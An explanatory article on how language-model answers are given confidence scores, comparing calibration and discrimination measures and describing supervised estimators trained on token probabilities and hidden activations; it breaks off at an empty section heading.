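# Supervised uncertainty estimation for language models and rank-based calibration of confidence

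## How a language model's confidence in an answer is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation assigns each answer a number intended to track how likely the answer is to be right. One approach is to train a small separate model on answers that people or programs have already marked. A second line of work concerns how to judge these numbers. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed rank-calibration, which checks whether lower uncertainty goes with better answers on average. Both lines of work build on older scores and on two older tests of a score's quality.

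A confidence score helps a system decide what to do with an answer. If the score is too low, the system can withhold the answer, pass the case to a person, or show the answer with a warning.

Suppose someone asks a language model where in England Judi Dench was born. The correct answer is York. The user normally sees only one answer, but the *target model* (the model whose answers are being scored) can write a different one each time, because it picks its tokens at random from the distribution it computes. Suppose it writes "York" with probability 0.5, "She was born in York" with probability 0.3 and "London" with probability 0.2, and that ten draws match those proportions exactly.

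### Marking the answers

A confidence score can only be tested against a *correctness score*, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The crudest correctness score is exact match, which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Exact match suits multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, but if the reference is "York", it gives "She was born in York" a 0 even though that answer is also correct.

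ROUGE, a family of measures from research on automatic summaries, counts shared wording instead. The version Huang and colleagues give divides the number of word sequences that the answer and reference share by the number in the reference. The full sentence now scores 1, but the wrong answer "She was not born in York" would also score 1.

The usual solution is to have another language model grade the answers. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to rate how well an answer agreed with the reference, from 0 to 100. Their prompt included the Dench question as a worked example, with "London" rated 0. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this kind of judge by comparing GPT-4o's judgments on 200 sampled items with those of two people and the newer GPT-5.5. The four judges agreed well on correctness, though the sample was small. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement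 and 0 is chance-level agreement.

### Scoring the answers

A *confidence score* is higher for answers thought more likely to be right, while an *uncertainty measure* is lower for them and may use any scale. However, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions vary between works and that some researchers use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably.

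The most direct measure comes from the probabilities the model computed while writing. For a question $x$ and an answer $\hat y$ with tokens $\hat y_1, \hat y_2, \dots$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$U_{\text{NLL}}(x,\hat y) = -\sum_{\ell} \ln P(\hat y_\ell \mid x, \hat y_{<\ell}),$$

where $\hat y_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens already written. Improbable text gets a high value. Long text tends to as well, since no token can lower the sum, and for that reason many researchers divide by the number of tokens:

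$$U_{\text{NLL-LN}}(x,\hat y) = \frac{1}{\text{len}(\hat y)}\,U_{\text{NLL}}(x,\hat y).$$

The exponential of this length-normalised form is the *perplexity*. Token entropy looks at the options the model had at each step, whichever one it took:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, \hat y_{<\ell}) \ln P(v \mid x, \hat y_{<\ell}),$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. Averaging $H_\ell$ over the answer gives one number, which is high when the model kept facing several live continuations.

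Predictive entropy moves from the one answer to all the answers the model might have given:

$$U_{\text{E}}(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice researchers estimate this from samples. Its weakness is that it treats a change of wording as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, repairs this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing (a second model does the grouping) and then taking the entropy over meanings $c$:

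$$U_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x).$$

Three further measures, from Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun, use only the text of the sampled answers. A model trained to recognise entailment gives each pair of answers an affinity between 0 and 1, which becomes the strength of the link between them in a graph. *Deg* is one minus the average link strength. *EigV* is calculated from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how the answers are linked, and approximates the number of separate clusters, hence roughly the number of different meanings. *Ecc*, short for eccentricity, uses the same matrix to give each answer a position and measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five models with trivia, school mathematics and programming problems.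 Deg and EigV performed best overall, though the results varied with the type of task.

Finally, researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, which is called *verbalized confidence*. Huang and colleagues gave a model the question and the finished answer and asked for a percentage. Others ask for the percentage in the same reply as the answer, or have a judge model assess how heavily the reply hedges.

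The table shows several of these measures calculated for the Dench question. Each word counts as one token, and a pair of answers has affinity 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they don't.

| Uncertainty measure | "York" | "She was born in York" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Length-normalised | 0.69 | 0.24 | 1.61 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
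| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deg | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EigV | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The likelihood rows rate two statements of the same fact differently, and dividing by length reverses which of the two looks safer. The values in the lower four rows are the same for every answer because these measures, like Ecc, depend only on the target model and the question. They can indicate that the model is likely to answer a question unreliably, but not whether a particular answer is good or bad. Negative log-likelihood, token entropy and verbalized confidence all apply to a particular answer. The graph also gives a confidence score for each answer, which is the answer's average link to all the samples. Here it is 0.8 for either version of York and 0.2 for London.

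The measures also use different scales. Deg stays between 0 and 1, EigV can be as high as the number of answers sampled, and Huang and colleagues observed semantic entropies above 100. Readers therefore can't interpret a score of 0.5 without knowing which measure produced it. Rank-calibration is largely a response to this problem.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers six questions, and a method gives its three correct answers confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and its three incorrect answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. We might judge the method by two criteria.

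*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a curve that plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the cut-off moves. The area has a simpler reading:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(\text{correct}) > s(\text{incorrect})\big).$$

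*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The six answers, three correct and three incorrect, make nine such pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the correct answer at 0.4 and the incorrect one at 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

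*Calibration* is agreement between the stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Of all the answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins, $N$ the number of answers, and acc and conf the accuracy and the mean confidence within the bin. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the six answers give a low bin with mean confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0.33, and a high bin with mean confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.67. The ECE is 0.083. A *reliability diagram* plots the same pairs, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated method puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mark overconfidence.

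Halving all six scores keeps their order, so AUROC is still 0.89. But the mean confidence drops from 0.55 to 0.275 while accuracy stays at 0.5, and the ECE with the same two bins rises to 0.225. A system that shows only answers scoring above 0.5 would now show none of the six, down from three.

Conversely, a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its ECE is near zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

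In practice, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can use them to rescale a miscalibrated score. Temperature scaling, a common method, does this by fitting a single constant. Such rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change AUROC and cannot fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

Poor calibration still matters to anyone who sets a confidence cut-off. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested a rule that deferred any answer scoring below 0.90. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was modestly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.049 on the Spanish questions and 0.062 on the English ones. The rule deferred 37 Spanish answers, of which only three were wrong, and 45 English answers, of which only four were wrong.

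Language models are more often overconfident than underconfident. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks, but is lower than their accuracy on the easiest tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%.

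ECE depends on how the answers are binned. A single bin for the six original scores gives 0.05, while ten equal bins give 0.35. Six answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the dependence persists in larger samples. ECE also depends on the target model's accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $|a-q|$, so of two such overconfident models with the same $q$, the more accurate one has the better ECE, even though both assign confidence identically. In their data, larger accuracy gaps between two models tended to go with larger ECE gaps (a correlation of −0.670 over 40 comparisons). The ranking often flipped when they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted the answers to equalise accuracy.

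### Do well-calibrated models also discriminate well?

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test so far, covering 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. The researchers asked each model to give a short analysis, an answer and a percentage confidence in a single reply, and to hedge its wording if unsure. They took three confidence scores from that reply, using the token probabilities, the stated percentage, and a separate judge model's rating of the hedging.

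They found that the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and close to zero for the hedging score. For example, on the hedging score, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an excellent ECE of 0.064 but a poor AUROC of 0.601, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano had an ECE of 0.252 and an AUROC of 0.781. Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of its questions correctly, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. A model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by sounding sure of every answer.

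The near-zero correlation for hedging is somewhat suspect, though, because small models often ignored the instructions and the judge tended to rate their malformed replies as highly uncertain. Those replies were also mostly wrong, which inflates the AUROC of weak models, as Tao and colleagues explain. Qwen3-0.6B answered only a quarter of the questions correctly but reached an AUROC of 0.763, above the 0.705 of the far larger Qwen3-32B. This inflation by itself pulls the correlation towards zero. The researchers also dropped 17% of replies on average because they could not extract an answer or a score from them.

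With the stated percentage, by contrast, calibration (measured by ECE) and discrimination (measured by AUROC) tend to improve together across models ranging from those barely able to do the task to some of the best of their day, though one doesn't reliably predict the other for any given model. In the study's full results, nearly every model with an ECE below 0.1 had an AUROC above 0.73, while models with an ECE above 0.5 mostly had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6.

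The token probabilities supply a cleaner case, since it compares models with their own earlier versions. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For the six Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested before and after it, the ECE of the token-probability score got worse every time, while AUROC rose in five of the six. For the 14-billion-parameter model, ECE went from 0.270 to 0.292 and AUROC from 0.595 to 0.700. (The paper's own discussion describes an improvement on both counts, which its tables do not bear out for this score.)

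In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) scored 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven datasets, most of them scientific. They also found that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most model families. Many tuned models put almost all the probability on one answer option, whether it was right or wrong. ECE can be low despite this collapse if the scores bunch near the model's average accuracy, so Müller and colleagues printed a calibration plot next to every ECE. Rescaling can't fix the collapsed scores, because they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Of the four methods they ran on long answers, only one was well calibrated. It samples ten responses and counts how many reach the same final answer. This takes ten times as much computation,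 and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

*System Switch* (2026) compares calibration with discrimination, which Müller and colleagues did not set out to do, for a new class of fast decision models on 600 command questions. The two best-calibrated models among those used without task-specific training, both with an ECE of 0.10, ranked in the middle by AUROC. The paper compares AUROC only between models of similar accuracy, because both AUROC and ECE vary with how good a model is at the task. A clearer example comes from the rheumatology tests, where Microsoft-Decision-1's confidence separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.811) but was far above its accuracy (ECE 0.331).

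AUROC is hard to use for the strongest models because it requires some wrong answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports it only where a model has at least five correct and five incorrect answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes on that paper's examination questions to show how well their confidence distinguishes incorrect answers from correct ones.

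## Training a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct

Apart from verbalized confidence, the measures described so far are fixed formulas, applied the same way to every model and task and never adjusted in light of past mistakes. A developer with a few thousand answers marked right or wrong can instead train an *estimator*, a small separate model that learns which signs tend to accompany right or wrong answers. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version of this method.

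The idea is much older than these models. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, borrowed it from speech recognition. Their software suggested the next one to four words while a translator typed, and they trained small neural networks to estimate the chance that each suggestion was correct. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, applied the idea to whole sentences, using 91 features of each translation. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, used it to decide when a question-answering model should decline to answer. Their estimator had seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. With it, the system could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the model's top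 probability alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits an estimator of this kind on trivia questions.

### What the estimator predicts

Liu and colleagues define the task as learning a function $g$ such that

$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the target model's answer, $y_{\text{true}}$ the reference answer and $s$ a correctness score between 0 and 1. Nobody has a reference answer at the moment of use, so $g$ has to predict the score from the question and the answer alone. The paper calls $g$ an uncertainty function, but its values are higher for better answers, which makes it a confidence score in the terms used here.

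The formula contains an expectation because the reference can vary. One question in the TriviaQA dataset asks who had a number one hit in the 1970s with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero". Paper Lace took the song to number one in Britain in 1974, and Bo Donaldson and the Heywoods did so in the United States. If people writing a reference were equally likely to name either band, the ideal score for "Paper Lace" would be 0.5. The dataset's reference lists only Bo Donaldson and the Heywoods, so "Paper Lace" gets a mark of 0.

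The definition is also stricter than calibration. A constant score of 0.9 may be perfectly calibrated, but it equals $g$ only if every answer has a 90% chance of being right. Because $g$ depends on the answer $y$, it can differ between two answers to the same question, unlike semantic entropy or Deg.

An estimator doesn't work with the raw text. It receives a list of numbers $v$ that describe the question and the answer, and it tries to predict the mark $z$. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

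$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\hat g(v))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid v)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[z \mid v]-\hat g(v))^2\big].$$

The first part is the variation in marks among answers with identical features, which no estimator can remove. The second is the gap between the estimator's output and the true average mark for answers with those features. Adding features can lower the first part but never raise it. When marked answers are limited, however, extra features may raise the second part, because the estimator begins to fit chance patterns. Much of the recipe below is meant to manage this trade-off.

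### Generating and marking the answers

The first step is to have the target model answer questions whose reference answers are known. Liu and colleagues used three open models, Meta's LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, all of them small and old by the standards of 2026. The models worked on four datasets:

- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions to answer from memory
- CoQA, which has questions about a passage supplied in the prompt
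- WMT-14, from which the models translated French sentences into English
- MMLU, which has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects

Each prompt opened with worked examples, five for MMLU and three for the other datasets. The models answered greedily, taking the most probable token at each step. For the two question-answering datasets, the researchers kept 2,000 answers for testing and trained on the rest.

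The second step is to mark the answers. On MMLU, an answer is either right or wrong. For questions with free-text answers, Liu and colleagues computed ROUGE-1, which counts the single words an answer shares with the reference answer, and marked an answer correct if it scored at least 0.3. For translation, they used BLEU, which is based on the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, and required a score above 0.3.

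These cut-offs change what the estimator learns. By definition, $g$ is the expected score, but an estimator trained on right-or-wrong marks predicts the probability that the score clears the cut-off. Answers certain to score 0.35 and answers certain to score 1 both have a target of 1. In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) predicted a continuous score because the boundary between good and bad translations is hard to find and isn't useful for some purposes, such as estimating how long an editor will need.

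The marks can also be wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, "Bo Donaldson" scores 0.67 against the reference "Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods", which is consistent with a version of ROUGE-1 that penalises both surplus and missing words. With this version and the reference "York", the answer "She was born in York" scores 0.33 and passes, but "She was born in York, England" scores 0.29 and fails. If the reference is "Judi Dench", "Judi" followed by any other one-word surname scores 0.5 and passes.

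Such errors can favor trained estimators over fixed formulas. Liu and colleagues marked the training and test answers by the same rule, so an estimator can score higher by learning the rule's mistakes, such as a tendency to mark wordy answers wrong. A fixed formula can't learn them. Part of the estimator's lead could therefore come from predicting ROUGE rather than correctness, and the AUROC figures don't show how large that part is.

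An early experiment suggests that training on inaccurate labels can make an estimator considerably worse. In *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, Quirk (2004) trained some estimators on 350 translations, each graded by six people, and others on 15,000 translations that a program had labelled by counting word errors. He tested both kinds against human grades for another 150 sentences. With linear regression, the human-graded examples gave an AUROC of 0.83, while the automatically labelled ones gave 0.78 or 0.66, depending on the cut-off for a good translation.

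### Turning an answer into numbers

The third step is to extract the features. The researcher runs the question followed by the answer through a language model, called the *tool model*, and records what it computes. In the simplest case, the tool model is the same model that wrote the answer.

Twenty of the features come from the model's token probabilities, ten for the answer and the same ten for the question. The table gives the ten answer features for "She was born in York" in the Judi Dench example. In that example, the model begins its answer with "York", "She" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every token after "She" has probability 1.

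| Quantity at each token | Largest | Smallest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Negative log-probability | 1.20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Probability | not used | not used | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Of these ten features, the average negative log-probability is the length-normalised likelihood measure, and the average entropy is the token-entropy measure. Liu and colleagues used the largest and average values of entropy and of negative log-probability as unsupervised baselines, so the estimator has the baselines among its inputs and can learn how to combine them. In the Dench example, all the uncertainty lies in the first word, where the model is partly choosing between two ways of stating the same fact. The average alone doesn't show that the uncertainty is concentrated in one word, but it does when combined with the maximum and the standard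 deviation.

The remaining features are *hidden activations*, the vectors that a language model's layers compute for each token. Liu and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, using the middle layer (the 16th of 32 in the LLaMA models and the 14th of 28 in Gemma-7B). Each vector has 4,096 entries in the LLaMA models, so the full list has 2 × 4,096 + 20 = 8,212 numbers. In Gemma-7B, each vector has 3,072 entries, so the full list has 6,164 numbers.

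Multiple-choice questions need fewer features because the answer is a single letter. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D to add up to 1, then used the four sorted values, their entropy and the activations at the answer letter. This gives 4,101 features for the LLaMA models.

### Fitting the estimator and scoring a new answer

Training on thousands of features invites the estimator to find coincidences, so the fourth step begins by discarding most of them. Liu and colleagues kept all the probability features and selected 300 activations in three batches of 100:

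- The first batch came from Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers kept the activations with the largest ones.
- The second batch had the highest mutual information with the mark. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it can detect relationships that don't follow a straight line.
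- The third batch had the strongest Pearson correlation with the mark, positive or negative, which picks out activations that rise or fall steadily with correctness.

Lasso evaluates the features jointly and tends to leave out redundant ones, whereas the other two criteria score each activation separately and may select many near-duplicates. Pruning had already helped in translation research, where Specia and colleagues cut 84 features to 32 and the typical error of their predictions fell from 1.67 to 1.50 points on a scale that ran to about 18.

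The estimator is a random forest, the same kind of model that Kamath and colleagues used. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data, because individual trees overfit badly. Each tree sorts answers into groups using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average entropy is above some value. Its prediction for an answer is the share of training answers in the same group that were marked correct. Liu and colleagues use 150 trees that apply at most eight tests in a row, and every test is chosen from a random subset of 45 features.

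To score a new answer, the software runs the question and answer through the tool model, extracts the selected features, and passes them to the forest, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The method never changes either language model and, unlike semantic entropy, doesn't require the target model to generate more answers.

In one example from the paper, LLaMA2-7B was asked which musical features the songs "A Secretary Is Not a Toy" and "The Company Way", and answered "The Pajama Game". The estimator scored this wrong answer 0.14 and the correct one, "How to Succeed in Business Without Really Trying", 0.33. A system with a cut-off above 0.14 would have withheld the wrong answer. In another example, Gemma-7B was asked which sitcom starred Leonard Rossiter as a supermarket manager, and answered "Rising Damp", in which he played a landlord. This time the estimator scored the wrong answer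 higher, giving it 0.86 and the correct one, "Tripper's Day", 0.15.

On the song question, LLaMA2-7B answered "Paper Lace", and the estimator scored that answer 0.83. Paper Lace had a British number one with the song, so the high score is easier to defend than the decision to mark the answer wrong, though Liu and colleagues present it as another confidently wrong answer.

### Three levels of access

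Not everyone can see inside the target model, so Liu and colleagues built three versions of the method.

The *white-box* version uses the full method, with the target model as its own tool model. It requires access to the target model's activations, so in practice the target must be an open model or one's own.

The *grey-box* version uses the token probabilities but not the activations. It has only 20 features, or five on MMLU, so it needs no feature selection, and the researchers used a smaller forest of 100 trees, each limited to four successive splits. Comparing it with the white-box version therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding activations, because the white-box version also has a more flexible forest.

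The *black-box* version uses only the target model's text. A different, open model, called the tool model, processes the question and answer and provides the features. Its token probabilities measure how likely the target model's answer is under the tool model. Gemma-7B was the tool model for both LLaMA models, and LLaMA2-7B was the tool model for Gemma-7B. Training still requires graded answers from the target model.

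### How well the estimators separate right answers from wrong ones

The baselines were the four probability measures, semantic entropy and verbalized confidence. The table compares the AUROC of the best of these six with that of the three trained versions on the tasks where the model writes free text.

| Dataset | Target model | Best unsupervised | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
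| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.745 |
| WMT-14 | Gemma-7B | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
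| WMT-14 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.700 |

On MMLU, the white-box estimator raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.833 for Gemma-7B, from 0.791 to 0.830 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.698 to 0.719 for LLaMA2-7B. The black-box estimator reached 0.765, 0.766 and 0.732 respectively.

The white-box version beat the best unsupervised measure in all twelve combinations of model and task, with a median gain of about 0.04. The gains varied widely. For LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, the share of right–wrong answer pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 23% to 10%, but for Gemma-7B on the same questions it fell only from about 14% to 12%.

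On the two question-answering datasets, the size of the gain depends largely on how poor the unsupervised measures were. On TriviaQA, white-box AUROC is between 0.874 and 0.897 for all three models, even though their best unsupervised measures range from 0.773 to 0.862. Gandrabur and Foster saw the same pattern two decades earlier, when their networks raised a weak translation model's AUROC from 0.802 to 0.868 but a stronger model's only from 0.860 to 0.864. LLaMA2-7B is an exception on MMLU, where it had the worst unsupervised scores of the three models and also gained the least.

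It is unclear why LLaMA2-7B's token probabilities did so badly on the free-text questions. On TriviaQA, the negative log-probability of an answer's least likely token gave an AUROC of 0.565 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.857 for Gemma-7B. For LLaMA2-7B, the black-box estimator even did better than the white-box one on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B, which read LLaMA2-7B's answers for the black-box estimator, encodes better information about whether they are right. LLaMA2-7B may also have often phrased its answers in ways that lowered their ROUGE scores, and the estimators may have learned to recognise the phrasing. Human marks on a few hundred of the answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

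Semantic entropy was never the best baseline, and verbalized confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than guessing. The poor performance of verbalized confidence is due more to the small size of these models than to the method, since many of the larger models that Tao and colleagues tested a year later did far better when they stated a percentage.

The comparison favors the trained estimators because they had thousands of graded answers from the same dataset as the test questions, while the baselines had none. The trained estimators' AUROC usually drops when the test questions come from a different dataset. But the comparison also favors the baselines, because it uses the best of six, picked after seeing the results, and a user would have to choose one beforehand. Average entropy was the best baseline for Gemma-7B on WMT-14, but on CoQA it tied for last among the four probability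 measures. With an estimator that takes several measures as inputs, the user doesn't have to choose one.

### Is supervision an upper bound?

An ideal trained estimator would set an upper bound on the AUROC of unsupervised measures computed from its features $v$, because no score computed from $v$ can have a higher AUROC than the true probability of correctness given $v$. Average entropy is one of the features in both the grey-box and white-box versions, so an ideal estimator of either kind could never do worse than average entropy.

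The argument applies only to measures that are among the features, which excludes semantic entropy and verbalized confidence. It also assumes that the estimator has learned the true probability, which would take unlimited data. The grey-box result for LLaMA3-8B on WMT-14 shows that this assumption matters in practice. Average entropy alone reached 0.729, while a forest that had average entropy among its twenty features reached 0.724. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, but average entropy could not have scored higher than the forest if the upper bound held in practice.

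The argument doesn't apply to the black-box version, because its features come from a different model, which may lack information contained in the target model's own probabilities. With LLaMA3-8B as the target, the black-box estimator had a lower AUROC than the entropy of the model's own output on three of the four tasks: 0.843 to 0.853 on TriviaQA, 0.700 to 0.729 on WMT-14 and 0.766 to 0.791 on MMLU. With 2,000 test answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.85 is a little under 0.01, so the TriviaQA gap could be chance, but the other two gaps are larger.

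These losses rarely matter to a user who needs the black-box version, because that user usually can't see the target model's token probabilities and so can't compute their entropy. That user can still use semantic entropy and verbalized confidence, the baselines that Liu and colleagues class as black-box. The black-box estimator beat semantic entropy on all nine free-text combinations, the only ones where semantic entropy was tested, and beat verbalized confidence on all twelve combinations. For a user who has the token probabilities, average entropy is worth trying first, since it needs no marked answers and will sometimes perform better.

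### Does better estimation bring better calibration?

AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so Liu and colleagues checked calibration separately on the free-text tasks. They first recalibrated the scores from every method, trained or not, by histogram binning, which sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. They had also tried temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, but both squeezed the scores into a narrow range such as 0.2 to 0.6.

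Their results only partly support their conclusion that a better estimator leads to better calibration. For LLaMA3-8B on CoQA, the white-box estimator separated right answers from wrong ones better than the average negative log-probability did (AUROC of 0.769 against 0.697), but it was worse calibrated (ECE of 0.122 against 0.031). An unsupervised measure had the lowest ECE in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

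There is little reason to expect ECE to follow AUROC after histogram binning. If a model is right 60% of the time and a method assigns its scores at random, about 60% of the answers in every bin are correct. Binning then replaces every score with roughly 0.6, so the ECE is close to zero.

Two other measures are better suited to the claim, because they reward discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the mark. For a perfectly calibrated method on a model with accuracy $a$, it equals

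$$a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(c),$$

so among calibrated methods the one whose scores vary most has the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score. The random method above gets 0.24. A method that correctly assigns 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.3 to the other half gets 0.15, although its ECE is no better. The second measure, log loss, is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the method assigned to what actually happened, and it punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

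In the paper, a trained estimator has the lowest log loss in eight of the nine combinations, as the claim predicts, but an unsupervised measure has the lowest Brier score in all nine. Log loss and Brier score can disagree when a method makes a few extremely confident mistakes, but such a consistent split is strange, particularly for LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, where the trained estimators have a much higher AUROC. Unless the Brier scores contain an error, they directly contradict the claim.

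## What internal activations add to the prediction

The white-box estimator outperformed the grey-box one in every test Liu and colleagues ran, and its only extra inputs were hidden activations. The activations may contain information about correctness that is missing from the target model's output. Or they may only help the estimator judge the question and answer as text, which another model could do equally well. Most of the work since 2024 has tried to distinguish these possibilities.

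### Why activations could hold extra information

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something extra. Take an ordinary classifier that reads an input $X$ and outputs a number $q$, its estimate of the chance that a label $Y$ is 1. Such classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. If the true chance for some input is $p$, the average cross-entropy is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

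which is lowest at $q=p$. With unlimited data and the freedom to use any function, training therefore produces $f^*(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x)$. It follows that

$$Y\perp X\mid f^*(X).$$

Once you have an ideal classifier's output, you can learn nothing more about the label from the input. If the classifier gives a photograph a 0.8 chance of showing a cat, looking at the photograph again won't improve that estimate. This is why recalibration methods such as temperature scaling adjust the output without using the input again.

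Other training objectives can break this property. For example, if the classifier minimises the absolute error $|Y-q|$ instead, its best output is 1 whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Inputs with $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$ then both get a 1, so the output loses information about $p$ that was in the input.

Liu and colleagues' formal statement is slightly too broad. It covers any objective whose best output differs from $p$, but such an output can still preserve all the information about $p$. For example, the loss $(Y-\sqrt{q})^2$ has its minimum at $q=p^2$, which is wrong as a probability, but inputs with different values of $p$ still get different outputs. The argument requires an objective that gives the same output to inputs with different values of $p$.

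Language models plausibly meet that condition. They train on a form of cross-entropy whose label is the next token of a text, not whether a finished answer is right. In the Judi Dench example, the model splits its probability between "York" and "She was born in York", which reflects wording as well as knowledge. The token probabilities may therefore leave out some information about correctness.

In the proof, $X$ is the whole input, and activations don't appear in it. The missing information might therefore be something the model never computes, in which case no probe could find it. The proof also gives no estimate of how much information is missing.

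Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a language model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's activations, so those activations hold at least as much information as the probabilities. The conversion may lose very little beyond the overall length of the activation vector, since the rest can usually be recovered from the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The grey-box estimator uses far less information than those full probabilities contain. Its twenty features are summaries, such as the average entropy, so its deficit could come from the summarising. The white-box estimator also reads a middle layer, which may hold information that later layers drop.

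### What the original experiments found

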